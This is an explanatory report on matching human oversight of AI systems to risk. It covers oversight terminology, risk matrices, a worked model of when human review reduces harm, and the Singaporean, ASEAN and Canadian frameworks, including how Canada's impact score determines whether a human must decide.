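# Matching human oversight of AI to risk: assessment frameworks and how they work in practice

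## Degrees of human oversight and how to compare them with risk

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist who checks the findings of an image-reading program and an official who reviews a benefits decision that software drafted. Software now makes or shapes decisions about credit, hiring, welfare and medical care. It makes mistakes, some of them serious, so lawmakers in many countries have asked for a person who can catch and correct them.

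Oversight takes time and money, so it makes little sense to have a person approve every minor output, such as a spelling correction. Many laws and guidelines therefore tie the amount of oversight to risk, with closer oversight where a mistake is more likely or would do more damage. Under frameworks from Singapore, Canada and the European Union, among others, an organisation rates the risk of a planned use of AI and uses the rating to determine how much oversight that use needs.

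A risk rating applies to a deployment scenario, meaning a particular AI system used for a particular task, by particular people, in a particular setting. The same language model carries little risk when it drafts a party invitation and much more when it drafts a patient's discharge letter. Much of the work of matching oversight to risk falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the one that built it.

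### What counts as oversight

People have used the phrase "human oversight" loosely, and after a seminar in 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law tried to define it more precisely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

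Oversight has to be deliberate, so a user who happens to notice a wrong answer is not an overseer. The organisation has to give someone the role, train that person and fit the role into its own structure. Often several people share it. In one example from Gaube and colleagues, software highlights regions of head CT scans that may show bleeding and attaches a probability to each. Radiologists or emergency doctors use these flags to make a diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The roles can overlap, since a radiologist who overrides a false alarm is using the tool and overseeing it at the same time.

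Overseers can reduce harm in more and less demanding ways. The least demanding is a handover, where a person takes control once the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Detecting errors is harder, because the AI may give no sign that anything is wrong. The hardest is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which people override the wrong outputs, keep the right ones, and do better than either the person or the AI would alone.

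Oversight in this sense overlaps with control, and some researchers want to separate the two. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as a hard limit in the code or a person who decides in real time what the system may do. They use "oversight" for what happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance to detect failures, remedy them, or give someone a reason to prevent the next one. Examples include appeals against automated judgments, liability rules and the reporting of near misses. Oversight that aims at prevention needs a control to act through, so an alarm for unusual behaviour prevents nothing unless the person who hears it can stop the system.

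The distinction between oversight and control depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as Manheim and Homewood point out. For example, an automated production line may have a human quality inspector at the end. If the system is the production line alone, the inspector oversees it from outside and remedies its failures. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector is part of its control. The inspector rejects the same faulty parts in both cases. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of boundary to management and add that it can affect how people run the production line.

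Regulators mostly use the broader sense. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It concentrates on real-time oversight because it sees this as the last point at which a person can act before an output takes effect. Manheim and Homewood would class much of that as control. The broad sense is more practical for comparing frameworks, since most of them count real-time review as oversight. Manheim and Homewood's distinction is still useful for checking a deployer's plans, because an organisation may have excellent audits but no way to stop a bad decision before it takes effect, or the reverse.

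### From ten levels to a few terms

The idea that human involvement comes in degrees long predates current AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people operate underwater vehicles, manipulators and sensors from a distance, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. It sets out a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves; one level up, it informs the person in time to stop the action. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

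The scale became a standard reference, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Critics objected that a single scale from manual to automatic cannot represent a system that is highly automated and also under close human control. One refinement, also from 2000, rates automation separately at four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a scan-reading program may do nearly all of the analysis but have no part in choosing the treatment.

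People debating policy needed a shorter classification, and by 2012 writers on military robots often sorted weapons into three groups. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes all three. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires while supervised by an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. The term "loop" probably comes from control theory, where a system continually measures and adjusts its own state.

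The terms then passed into civilian policy. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), presented by an expert group that advised the Commission, list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve proper oversight. They understandably omit human-out-of-the-loop, since it means that no human oversees individual decisions. Human-in-command also covers the decision whether to use the system at all, which the military terms left out.

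| Term | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it. | A loan officer signs each refusal that a credit-scoring program proposes. |
| Human-on-the-loop | The AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. | A control-room operator watches a fleet of delivery robots and can halt any of them. |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI acts with no person able to override individual decisions. | A filter deletes spam that nobody ever looks at. |
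| Human-in-command | People decide whether, when and how to use the AI at all. | A hospital board withdraws a triage tool from the children's ward. |

The first three rows form a scale, and the overseer's workload generally falls from the first row to the third. Human-in-command is separate from that scale. The hospital board is in command whether the triage tool runs with or without a doctor's approval.

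These terms are not used consistently. Singapore's government writes "human-over-the-loop" for human-on-the-loop. Some authors use "human-in-command" for an arrangement in which a person takes an active part in every decision, which would put it above human-in-the-loop on the scale. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) follows the common usage, in which humans are either part of the system's operating cycle or supervisors who intervene only when necessary. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review students' chats with an AI, defines oversight more narrowly, as a form of human-on-the-loop, and treats a person who must approve every output as merely a gate in the process. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on common terms in a draft standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, one part of which covers human oversight. Until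 the terms are settled, anyone comparing two frameworks has to look at what the person does under each.

### Rating the risk

Most risk ratings combine the severity of a harm with its probability. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a table with grades of severity along one side, grades of probability along the other, and a priority level in each cell. A harm that is "major" and "unlikely" might be rated "medium". An oversight framework then matches each cell, or a score used in its place, to a degree of oversight.

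Risk matrices are popular because anyone can fill one in during a meeting, but they are crude. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, or even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

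An example shows how this last error arises. Let severity and probability each run from 0 to 1, and let risk be their product. A four-cell matrix divides both scales at 0.5. It rates a hazard "low" if both values are low and "medium" if only one is high. Hazard A has probability 0.1 and severity 0.65, so its risk is 0.065 and the matrix rates it "medium". Hazard B has probability 0.4 and severity 0.35, so its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large, but the matrix rates it "low". Such reversals arise most readily when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, as is normally the case. Cox found that a matrix can then lead to decisions worse than random ones.

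Risk ratings also depend on judgment, because nobody can grade severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Cox notes that two users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk, so two deployers of identical software could in good faith arrive at different oversight duties. This is a reason to ask for the argument behind a rating, but a matrix will still separate the risk of a film recommendation from that of a cancer diagnosis.

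A table that rates risk only by severity and probability leaves out detectability, which is how likely someone is to notice an error before it causes harm. Two errors can be equally severe and equally probable but differ greatly in detectability. For example, a pharmacist will query a prescription for a thousand tablets a day, but may miss a dose that is wrong by half because it can look ordinary.

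An assessment can measure inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards are counted, or residual risk, which is what remains after them. Gaube and colleagues describe the oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems as a way to mitigate residual risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. On that view, the human overseer is the last safeguard and deals with the risks that the others did not remove.

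A deployer who confuses the two readings can argue in a circle. For example, a company might rate its hiring software as low-risk because a recruiter checks every rejection, then use that rating to conclude that nobody needs to check the rejections. To avoid this, the deployer should base its decision about whether human oversight is needed on a risk rating that doesn't count the effect of that oversight, though it can count other safeguards.

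### Comparing expected with actual oversight

With these pieces in hand, anyone can check a deployment in four steps.

1. Describe the deployment scenario: the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them.
2. Rate its risk by the rules of the chosen framework.
3. Read off the expected oversight, which is the level that the framework attaches to that rating.
4. Compare it with the actual oversight, which is what the overseers do in practice, including how often they catch errors in time.

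The difference between expected and actual oversight is the oversight gap.

The fourth step takes the most work because a job description or flow chart won't provide the answer. The preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out for monitoring and intervening are a good checklist. Overseers need to get the relevant information in time to use it, notice the important detail, and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that works in the situation. If any one of these is missing, the others are not enough. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, writing down the roles showed that there were two official overseers and that each could leave the job to the other. A chart of responsibilities might well have hidden this weakness.

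Suppose a hospital's framework rates the CT software as high-risk, because a missed bleed can kill, and expects a radiologist to confirm every report. If the radiologist on the night shift has only a few seconds for each scan, the hospital formally meets that expectation but still has too little oversight. Now suppose the same hospital makes a doctor approve every automatic appointment reminder. A wrong reminder is a nuisance that a phone call can fix, so a sensible framework would expect little or no review, and the hospital has too much oversight. Approving reminders takes up the doctor's time, delays the reminders, and leaves less attention for the scans. The doctor also sometimes introduces an error into a correct reminder.

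Too little oversight gets most of the public attention, and much of the evidence concerns people who have the formal power to decide but seldom use it. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS gives the example of the Durham police in England, who in 2017 began using a program called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they frequently followed HART's assessment. Agreement alone does not prove bias, since the program may often have been right. But the EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if people accept the output chiefly because a machine produced it. It advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as though it acted by itself and to arrange oversight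 accordingly.

Overseers may also lack the power to act. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, however carefully its members checked it.

Too much oversight causes less scandal than too little and is harder to document. Manheim and Homewood give the example of automated fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set strict limits in advance and build them into the design. Requiring human approval would stop the engine without making the pump safer. In slower settings, reviewers can make mistakes of their own, and Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which human oversight introduced errors and biases. Whether a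 reviewer does more good than harm depends partly on how many errors they correct and how many they introduce.

### When a reviewer helps: an illustration

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI system makes decisions one at a time, and a person reviews each one. Each review has one of four outcomes: the reviewer stops an AI error, misses an AI error, lets a correct output stand, or wrongly overturns a correct output. Only missed errors and wrongful overrides do harm.

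Let p be the probability that the AI errs, and d the probability that the reviewer stops an error in time. Let f be the probability that the reviewer overturns a correct output. An uncaught error costs S, and a wrongful override costs T. The expected harm per decision is then

p(1 − d)S + (1 − p)fT.

Without a reviewer it would be pS. Subtracting one from the other shows that review reduces harm only if

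pdS > (1 − p)fT.

On the left is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and on the right the harm that the reviewer adds.

Suppose the AI errs in 2% of cases (p = 0.02), and the reviewer stops 60% of the errors (d = 0.6) but overturns 5% of the correct outputs (f = 0.05). In 10,000 decisions, the reviewer stops 120 of the AI's 200 errors and overturns 490 of its 9,800 correct outputs. If an uncaught error and a wrongful override do equal harm (S = T = 1), review prevents harm of 0.012 per decision and adds 0.049. Total harm per decision nearly triples, from 0.020 to 0.057, even though the reviewer catches most of the errors. If an uncaught error does a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful override (S = 100, T = 1), the same reviewer prevents harm of 1.2 per decision and adds 0.049, so total harm falls from 2 to about 0.85. Review breaks even when an uncaught error does about four times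 as much harm as a wrongful override.

The table varies the numbers, with T = 1 throughout.

| Case | p | d | f | S | Harm without review | Harm with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap errors | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| Very costly errors | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 100 | 2.000 | 0.849 |
| Moderately costly errors | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| The same, with a less alert reviewer | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.209 |
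| The same, with a better AI and the alert reviewer | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Very costly errors, with every output approved unread | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The term pdS supports the basic idea behind risk-based oversight, since a competent reviewer becomes more worthwhile as either probability (p) or severity (S) rises. Those are the two sides of a risk matrix, but the matrix leaves out d, which multiplies them. For errors of moderate severity, a drop in d from 0.6 to 0.2 turns a useful reviewer into a slightly harmful one without changing the risk rating.

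A more accurate AI can also make human review do more harm than good. If errors become ten times rarer, the reviewer has a tenth as many to catch but about as many correct outputs to wrongly change. The reviewer may also become less alert because, as Gaube and colleagues note, people are bad at watching passively for long periods. The model leaves this out by holding d fixed.

A deployer also cannot set d and f freely. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until they seem strong enough to warrant an intervention. An overseer who acts on weaker cues will generally stop more errors but also overturn more correct outputs, so d and f rise together. Better information, training or a clearer screen can raise d without raising f.

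The model omits much else, including the reviewer's salary, the effects of delay and who suffers the harm. An average can hide a rare disaster, or a run of errors that all fall on one group of people. The model also covers only the review of single outputs, whereas overseers who study the results of many decisions, and then have the system retrained or withdrawn, can change p itself.

Still, the model shows how little an oversight label conveys. "Human-in-the-loop" means that the output waits until a person approves it, but the label does not specify d. In the last row of the table, a system with a human in the loop has the same expected harm as a system without one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* makes the same point, arguing that an approval step passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Manheim and Homewood describe a "veneer" of oversight over what is essentially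 an automated process, though they accept that careful design can make such a loop effective. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers catch errors.

The label "human-on-the-loop" is no more informative. The operator of the American C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can veto the machine. But according to the military writer P. W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quote, the operator has about half a second to do so, and few are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment. Human Rights Watch therefore count a weapon as fully autonomous, whatever its label, if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

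## Singapore's matrix of probability and severity of harm

Singapore was early to turn risk-based oversight into steps that a company could follow. Its data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), launched a governance framework at Davos in January 2019 and a second edition there a year later. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is voluntary. It is meant for organisations in any sector that deploy AI at scale, but not for those that have only updated off-the-shelf software that now includes AI. Paragraphs 3.8 to 3.18 cover how much human oversight a use of AI should have.

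### From commercial aims to a degree of oversight

An organisation starts by weighing its aim in using AI, such as consistent decisions, lower costs or a new product feature, against the risks. PDPC wants it to consider its own values and the norms of the places where it operates, since an advertisement for gaming may be acceptable in one country but not in another. Some risks appear only across a group. If enough investors follow the same stock-recommendation algorithm, they may all trade at once and make the market more volatile, even if each recommendation was reasonable. The organisation should record its reasoning in a risk impact assessment and review it periodically.

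It then places the use of AI in a matrix with two rows, for high and low severity of harm, and two columns, for high and low probability. Harm here means harm to a person or organisation from a decision about them. Finally, it chooses among three degrees of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop (Singapore's usual name for human-on-the-loop) and human-out-of-the-loop.

PDPC's one fully worked case is an online shop that wants software to recommend food products automatically, based on customers' browsing and past purchases. The severity of harm is low because customers can ignore recommendations for things they don't want. The probability may be high or low, depending on how well the software works. PDPC concludes that the recommendations need no human intervention, though the shop should regularly reassess the risk as norms and values change.

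This conclusion holds at either probability, so it depends only on severity. The example covers both cells in the low-severity row, at least for harms this slight, but the text assigns no degree of oversight to the cells in the high-severity row. PDPC's infographic *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) places the three degrees on a single scale of "severity and probability of harm", from human-out-of-the-loop at the low end to human-in-the-loop at the high end. A harm that is both severe and likely therefore calls for human-in-the-loop, but it is unclear where a severe but unlikely harm belongs on the scale.

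Two companies can follow the framework carefully and still choose different degrees of oversight for the same risk. Suppose both maintain lifts and use the same software to decide whether a lift with an unusual vibration can keep running. The software wrongly clears a dangerous lift once in 10,000 decisions, so both companies rate the harm as severe but improbable. One has an engineer approve every clearance, because death is irreversible. The other lets the software clear lifts by itself while an engineer watches a screen and can stop any lift. Its managers reason that an engineer who approved 100 clearances a day would meet a dangerous one about once in 100 working days, and would probably stop looking closely.

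PDPC acknowledges that the online shop is a simple illustration and suggests that organisations test the method on harder cases.

### How companies chose

Several companies describe how they chose a degree of oversight, and they considered more than the matrix's two axes. Suade Labs, which sells software that turns financial institutions' detailed data into the reports regulators require, chose human-in-the-loop for the results. It considered severity, since a wrong result could put a client in breach of regulations at significant cost. It also considered that people need legal or policy knowledge to interpret the output correctly, which is on neither axis but affects how many errors a reviewer will catch. Suade does not estimate probability in its account.

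Suade chose human-over-the-loop oversight for tuning the model because clients differ in which errors they prefer. By default, the software favours false positives (false alarms) over false negatives (missed problems), but some clients want the reverse, so people can adjust the setting. Treating the two tasks separately makes sense because they carry different risks, but they do affect each other. A client who asks for fewer false alarms will usually get more missed problems, which a reviewer will find harder to notice because the software doesn't flag them.

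Grab, a Singapore-based ride and food delivery company, uses AI to allocate trips to drivers. The model considers which types of trip a driver prefers and where the driver likes to start and end the day. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds to check each one, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers working at once. Grab also judged that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. It chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach and continuously reviews the model's performance.

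This choice is reasonable for a single trip, but a test based on harm to life leaves out other harms, such as lost income. A model that slightly disfavours some drivers could cost them a good deal over a year, even if no single allocation looks wrong. This resembles the group-level risk that PDPC describes for stock recommendations. A person approving trips one by one would probably miss it. Grab's continuing review could catch it, but only if the reviewers look at drivers' earnings as well as cancellations.

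DBS, a Singaporean bank, consulted the matrix, according to PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, a companion collection of company examples. The bank already had a system without AI that flagged possible money laundering, but it produced many false alarms, which staff had to check by hand. DBS added an AI model that estimates whether each alert is false. Staff skip an alert if the model is highly confident that it is false and review it if the model's confidence is low. They examine alerts with a high risk rating in detail. DBS classes this as human-over-the-loop.

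In practice, the label covers both the alerts that reach staff, who decide what to do about them, and the alerts that the filter dismisses, which nobody routinely looks at. The amount of oversight therefore depends on the confidence threshold that separates the two groups, and the bank could move that threshold a long way without changing the label.

DBS tested the filter thoroughly. It trained the model on about 8,000 alerts from one year and tested it on about 4,500 others. It then ran the old and new systems side by side for four months, on about 4,600 more alerts. The bank checks the model's performance every month, and a committee must approve any adjustment. A side-by-side run can show how many truly suspicious alerts the filter would have dismissed, but PDPC does not report this figure, which matters most for judging the threshold.

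HSBC adopted human-in-the-loop for all its AI, citing its large customer base and strong regulatory scrutiny. This policy sets the expected level of oversight without a matrix. When someone applies for a loan, a neural network scores the application, and staff consider the score alongside the applicant's debts and credit history before they decide. To assess the oversight staff actually provide, one would also need to know how often they depart from the score and whether they are right to do so.

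### When review is not feasible

In Grab's case, the low severity of harm and the large number of decisions were both reasons to have no human reviewer. In other cases, these considerations can conflict. A footnote in the second edition lists further factors that an organisation may consider, without ranking them: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether it is "operationally feasible or meaningful" for a person to take part. PDPC gives high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles as examples where human-in-the-loop would not work. In both, an error can do severe harm, which is a reason to involve a person, but decisions are made too quickly for a person to take part.

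The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) is a self-assessment guide prepared with the Singaporean authorities. It recommends considering human-out-of-the-loop when it is impractical for people to review every recommendation, as with an airline's forecasts for spare parts or a shop's daily restocking. Mistakes in these examples would mostly do little harm, but the advice sets no upper limit on severity.

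The guide also lists risk appetite, user experience and operational cost as factors in choosing oversight. The compendium's account of Callsign, a London company that helps clients verify people's identities, shows how these might work. A bank that uses its software may want less human intervention in corporate transactions than in retail ones, because wrongly interrupting a corporate payment can cause serious harm. It could stop a payroll, for example. But the bank may also reduce human involvement to save money or to improve poor customer satisfaction scores, even though the risk of fraud is the same.

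The deployer also partly determines whether human review is feasible. A company can design a service to make thousands of decisions a minute, then cite the volume as the reason nobody reviews them. Sometimes speed is the whole benefit of the service, but a deployer should have to show that a slower version, or one that holds back only the riskiest decisions for review, would not be adequate.

PDPC's advice is firmer for safety-critical systems, where it considers it prudent to ensure that a person can take control, with enough information from the system to make meaningful decisions, or can shut the system down safely if human control is not possible. The World Economic Forum's guide adds that developers could design a model to flag cases where its confidence is very low, so that a person can review them. Together, these suggest that for severe risks, if nobody can approve each action, someone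 should be able to take over, and failing that, the system should be able to stop safely.

This works well for a trading program, which can usually stop placing orders, but less well for a car on a motorway, where a sudden stop is dangerous. It also leaves open what to do about severe harms outside safety-critical systems, such as when a program wrongly refuses credit to thousands of people.

Elsewhere in the framework, PDPC advises organisations to consider alternatives to AI if the cost of using it ethically exceeds the expected benefits. A deployer that cannot arrange the oversight a severe risk requires could decide, by the same reasoning, not to use AI for the task. PDPC does not include this decision in its method, but it would be a sensible final step.

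Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, dealt with the conflict more directly in its 2024 model framework. The framework assigns human-in-the-loop to high-risk systems and allows human-out-of-the-loop for minimal or low risks. If the risks are not negligible, or if human-in-the-loop is not practicable or cost-effective, an organisation may consider "human-in-command", in which people oversee the system and intervene whenever necessary. Most other frameworks would call that human-on-the-loop. The rule keeps some oversight in place when individual review is impractical, but the "cost-effective" condition still lets a deployer reduce oversight to save money.

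### The case for leaving it open

PDPC had good reasons not to write stricter rules. It wanted one baseline for every sector, and no single definition of severe harm can fit both a hospital's wrong diagnosis and a clothing store's wrong recommendation. Finance, healthcare and law may have their own rules, which still apply whether or not an organisation adopts the framework. PDPC also encourages public agencies to adapt the framework for their sectors.

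*Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) describes Singapore's approach as quasi-regulation, meaning the government influences businesses without binding them by law. Officials can learn how companies use AI before deciding what rules, if any, to write. Allen and colleagues see advantages in this for a small country that imports much of its technology, and note that Singapore can legislate quickly if it needs to. They also question whether voluntary compliance will provide enough accountability as AI becomes more widespread.

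The need for flexibility explains why PDPC let the definition of harm depend on context, but it does not explain the empty cells in the matrix. PDPC could have let each sector decide what counts as severe and still recommended a minimum degree of oversight for severe but unlikely harms. Without that minimum, a company can choose the degree of oversight that suits its budget and document its reasons.

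### How Southeast Asia adopted the matrix

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) reproduces Singapore's matrix in its regional guide on AI governance (ASEAN, 2024) and repeats the factors in the footnote almost word for word. The guide's risk assessment template is also adapted from Singapore's, as the National Law Review notes. Unlike PDPC, ASEAN adds three risk tiers and attaches a level of human control to each. The table shows how the two texts apply to the four cells, with ASEAN's wording taken literally.

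| Severity and probability of harm | PDPC, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity, low probability | Human-out-of-the-loop, in the online shop example | Minimal risk, with minimal human intervention |
| Low severity, high probability | Human-out-of-the-loop, in the online shop example | High risk, with a high degree of human control |
| High severity, low probability | No degree assigned | High risk, with a high degree of human control |
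| High severity, high probability | No degree assigned in the text; human-in-the-loop in the infographic | High risk, with human-in-the-loop |

The trouble comes from ASEAN's definition of high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability, which makes either one enough. The online shop would then count as high-risk if its recommendations were often poor. That cannot be the intention, because ASEAN itself gives product recommendations as an example of human-out-of-the-loop. The definition also leaves no cell for medium risk, the tier in which people have either full or supervisory control. If high risk required both high severity and high probability, the two cells where only one is high could be medium. The lift companies could then still choose different degrees of oversight, since the medium tier allows both.

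ASEAN does improve on the original in other ways. It asks how many people the system could affect, and whether the system's output is the only input to a decision or one of many. It also warns of automation bias, which it calls "rubber stamping risk", and asks reviewers to take the time to assess each recommendation.

ASEAN has since supplemented the guide with policy recommendations on generative AI (ASEAN, 2025). Singapore launched a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

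## Canada's impact score and the rule that a human must decide

Canada's federal government leaves its departments less choice than Singapore leaves companies. Departments must follow the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Secretariat of the Treasury Board of Canada, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. Before a department starts using an automated decision system, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that the Secretariat maintains. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide cases by itself at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

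The directive took effect in April 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments in 2021, 2023 and 2025, the latest on 24 June 2025. The questionnaire has also changed, so raw scores from different years are not directly comparable. Its designers call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

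### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Granting a permit, paying a benefit and opening an investigation into someone's conduct all count. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive binds about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it. National security systems are also outside the directive, though the government wants departments to follow as much of it as they can without harming security.

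A system can be in scope without using AI. Rules that staff wrote by hand count if they replace or assist human judgment. A program that only enforces a legal age limit of 18 is out of scope, because applying the limit takes no judgment.

The directive also covers partial automation, in which a system contributes to an officer's decision, even if it only scores an applicant or summarises a file. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), for example, records an assessment of a virtual assistant that looks up and summarises pay rules for the government's pay advisers.

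The rule that a human must make the final decision mainly restrains systems that would otherwise decide alone. It changes little for tools that only advise, because a human already makes the decision. The harder problem with these tools is automation bias, as with the Durham police.

### From answers to an impact level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or measures that reduce the risk. Points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169. The mitigation questions can add up to 77 points.

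| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating and the people served | 10 | 22 |
| System, such as who built it and what it can do | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, such as whether anyone can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data, such as the use of personal information | 16 | 55 |

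A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. The directive describes Level I decisions as having little or no impact, with effects that are often reversible and brief, and Level IV decisions as having very high impact, with effects that are often irreversible and perpetual.

Adding up points avoids the empty cells in Singapore's matrix, because every combination of answers leads to a level. But low scores in some areas can offset a very high score in another. The impact questions are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the data questions. A system that scored the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere would have 31% of the total and be placed at Level II, where no human has to make the decision. It would need at least 33 points from other areas to reach Level III. Many systems with grave effects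 would get those points, since they tend to use personal data and draw on several sources. But the total measures a project's complexity and sensitivity as well as the harm a wrong decision would do.

The questionnaire also accounts for probability only loosely. Departments used to rate the impact that a decision "will likely" have on people's rights, health and economic interests. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) changes "will likely" to "could". It also adds a question about the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. Both changes should push departments to think about what happens when the system fails. But none of the questions is about how often it fails, so two programs that make the same kind of decision can get the same score even if one errs ten times as often.

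### Who decides at each level

The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, sets the existing text beside the proposed wording. The table summarises the part on human involvement.

| | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|
| Text of April 2023 | The system may decide without direct human involvement. | The process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. |
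| Draft of November 2024 | The system may still decide without direct human involvement, but people take part in quality assurance and can override it. | A human must make the final decision. People also review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override it. |

The government adopted the amendments to the directive in June 2025. The final directive is numbered differently from the draft, so the draft is a guide to the changes but may not match the final wording. The basic scheme remains. In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still listed the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase at higher impact levels.

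The added words matter most at the lower levels, where the 2023 text allowed a system to run with a human out of the loop. The draft moves these systems towards human-on-the-loop oversight, though perhaps not all the way, because quality assurance can mean either watching decisions as the system makes them or checking a sample of files every few months. If someone only checks samples, a wrong decision may stand until the person affected complains, even though an officer could have overridden it.

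At the higher levels, the 2023 text specified who makes the decision but not how carefully they must make it. The draft adds a duty to review. It also requires departments to document every override, complaint and unexpected effect, and to use these records to correct problems. The records would help anyone trying to measure actual oversight, but a department with very few overrides may have either an accurate system or inattentive officers. Finding out which would require rechecking a sample of the decisions that officers did not override.

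### How mitigation can remove the human decision

The level depends on the current score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its current score is 15% lower than its raw score. Otherwise the two scores are the same.

Suppose a department builds a program that decides applications for a disability benefit, and the department's answers add up to a raw score of 95. That is 56% of 169, which puts the program at Level III, so an officer must make each final decision. If the department also reaches the mitigation threshold, it deducts 14.25 points. The score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which puts the program at Level II and allows it to refuse applicants by itself. A wrong refusal would hurt an applicant just as much as before, although the department's safeguards may have made wrong refusals rarer.

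A raw score crosses a line in this way if it is above the line but falls to or below it when multiplied by 0.85. The line between Levels II and III is at 84.5 points, and 84.5 divided by 0.85 is about 99.4, so whole-number scores from 85 to 99 cross it. The same calculation for the other two lines gives this table.

| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
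| 0–42 | I | I |
| 43–49 | II | I |
| 50–84 | II | II |
| 85–99 | III | II |
| 100–126 | III | III |
| 127–149 | IV | III |
| 150–169 | IV | IV |

The published bands use whole percentages, such as 26% to 50% and 51% to 75%, which leaves gaps between them. The table places the cutoffs at exactly 25%, 50% and 75%. If the tool rounds to the nearest percent, each range of scores that changes level would move up by one point, and the human-decision rule would stop applying for scores from 86 to 100.

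A single mitigation point can change the oversight requirements. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs 62 mitigation points to reach the threshold. The benefit program in the example needs an officer for every decision if it has 61 points, but none if it has 62. Under the 2023 text, the same step from Level III to Level II also removes the requirements that staff complete training courses and that the deputy head, the department's most senior official, approve the system.

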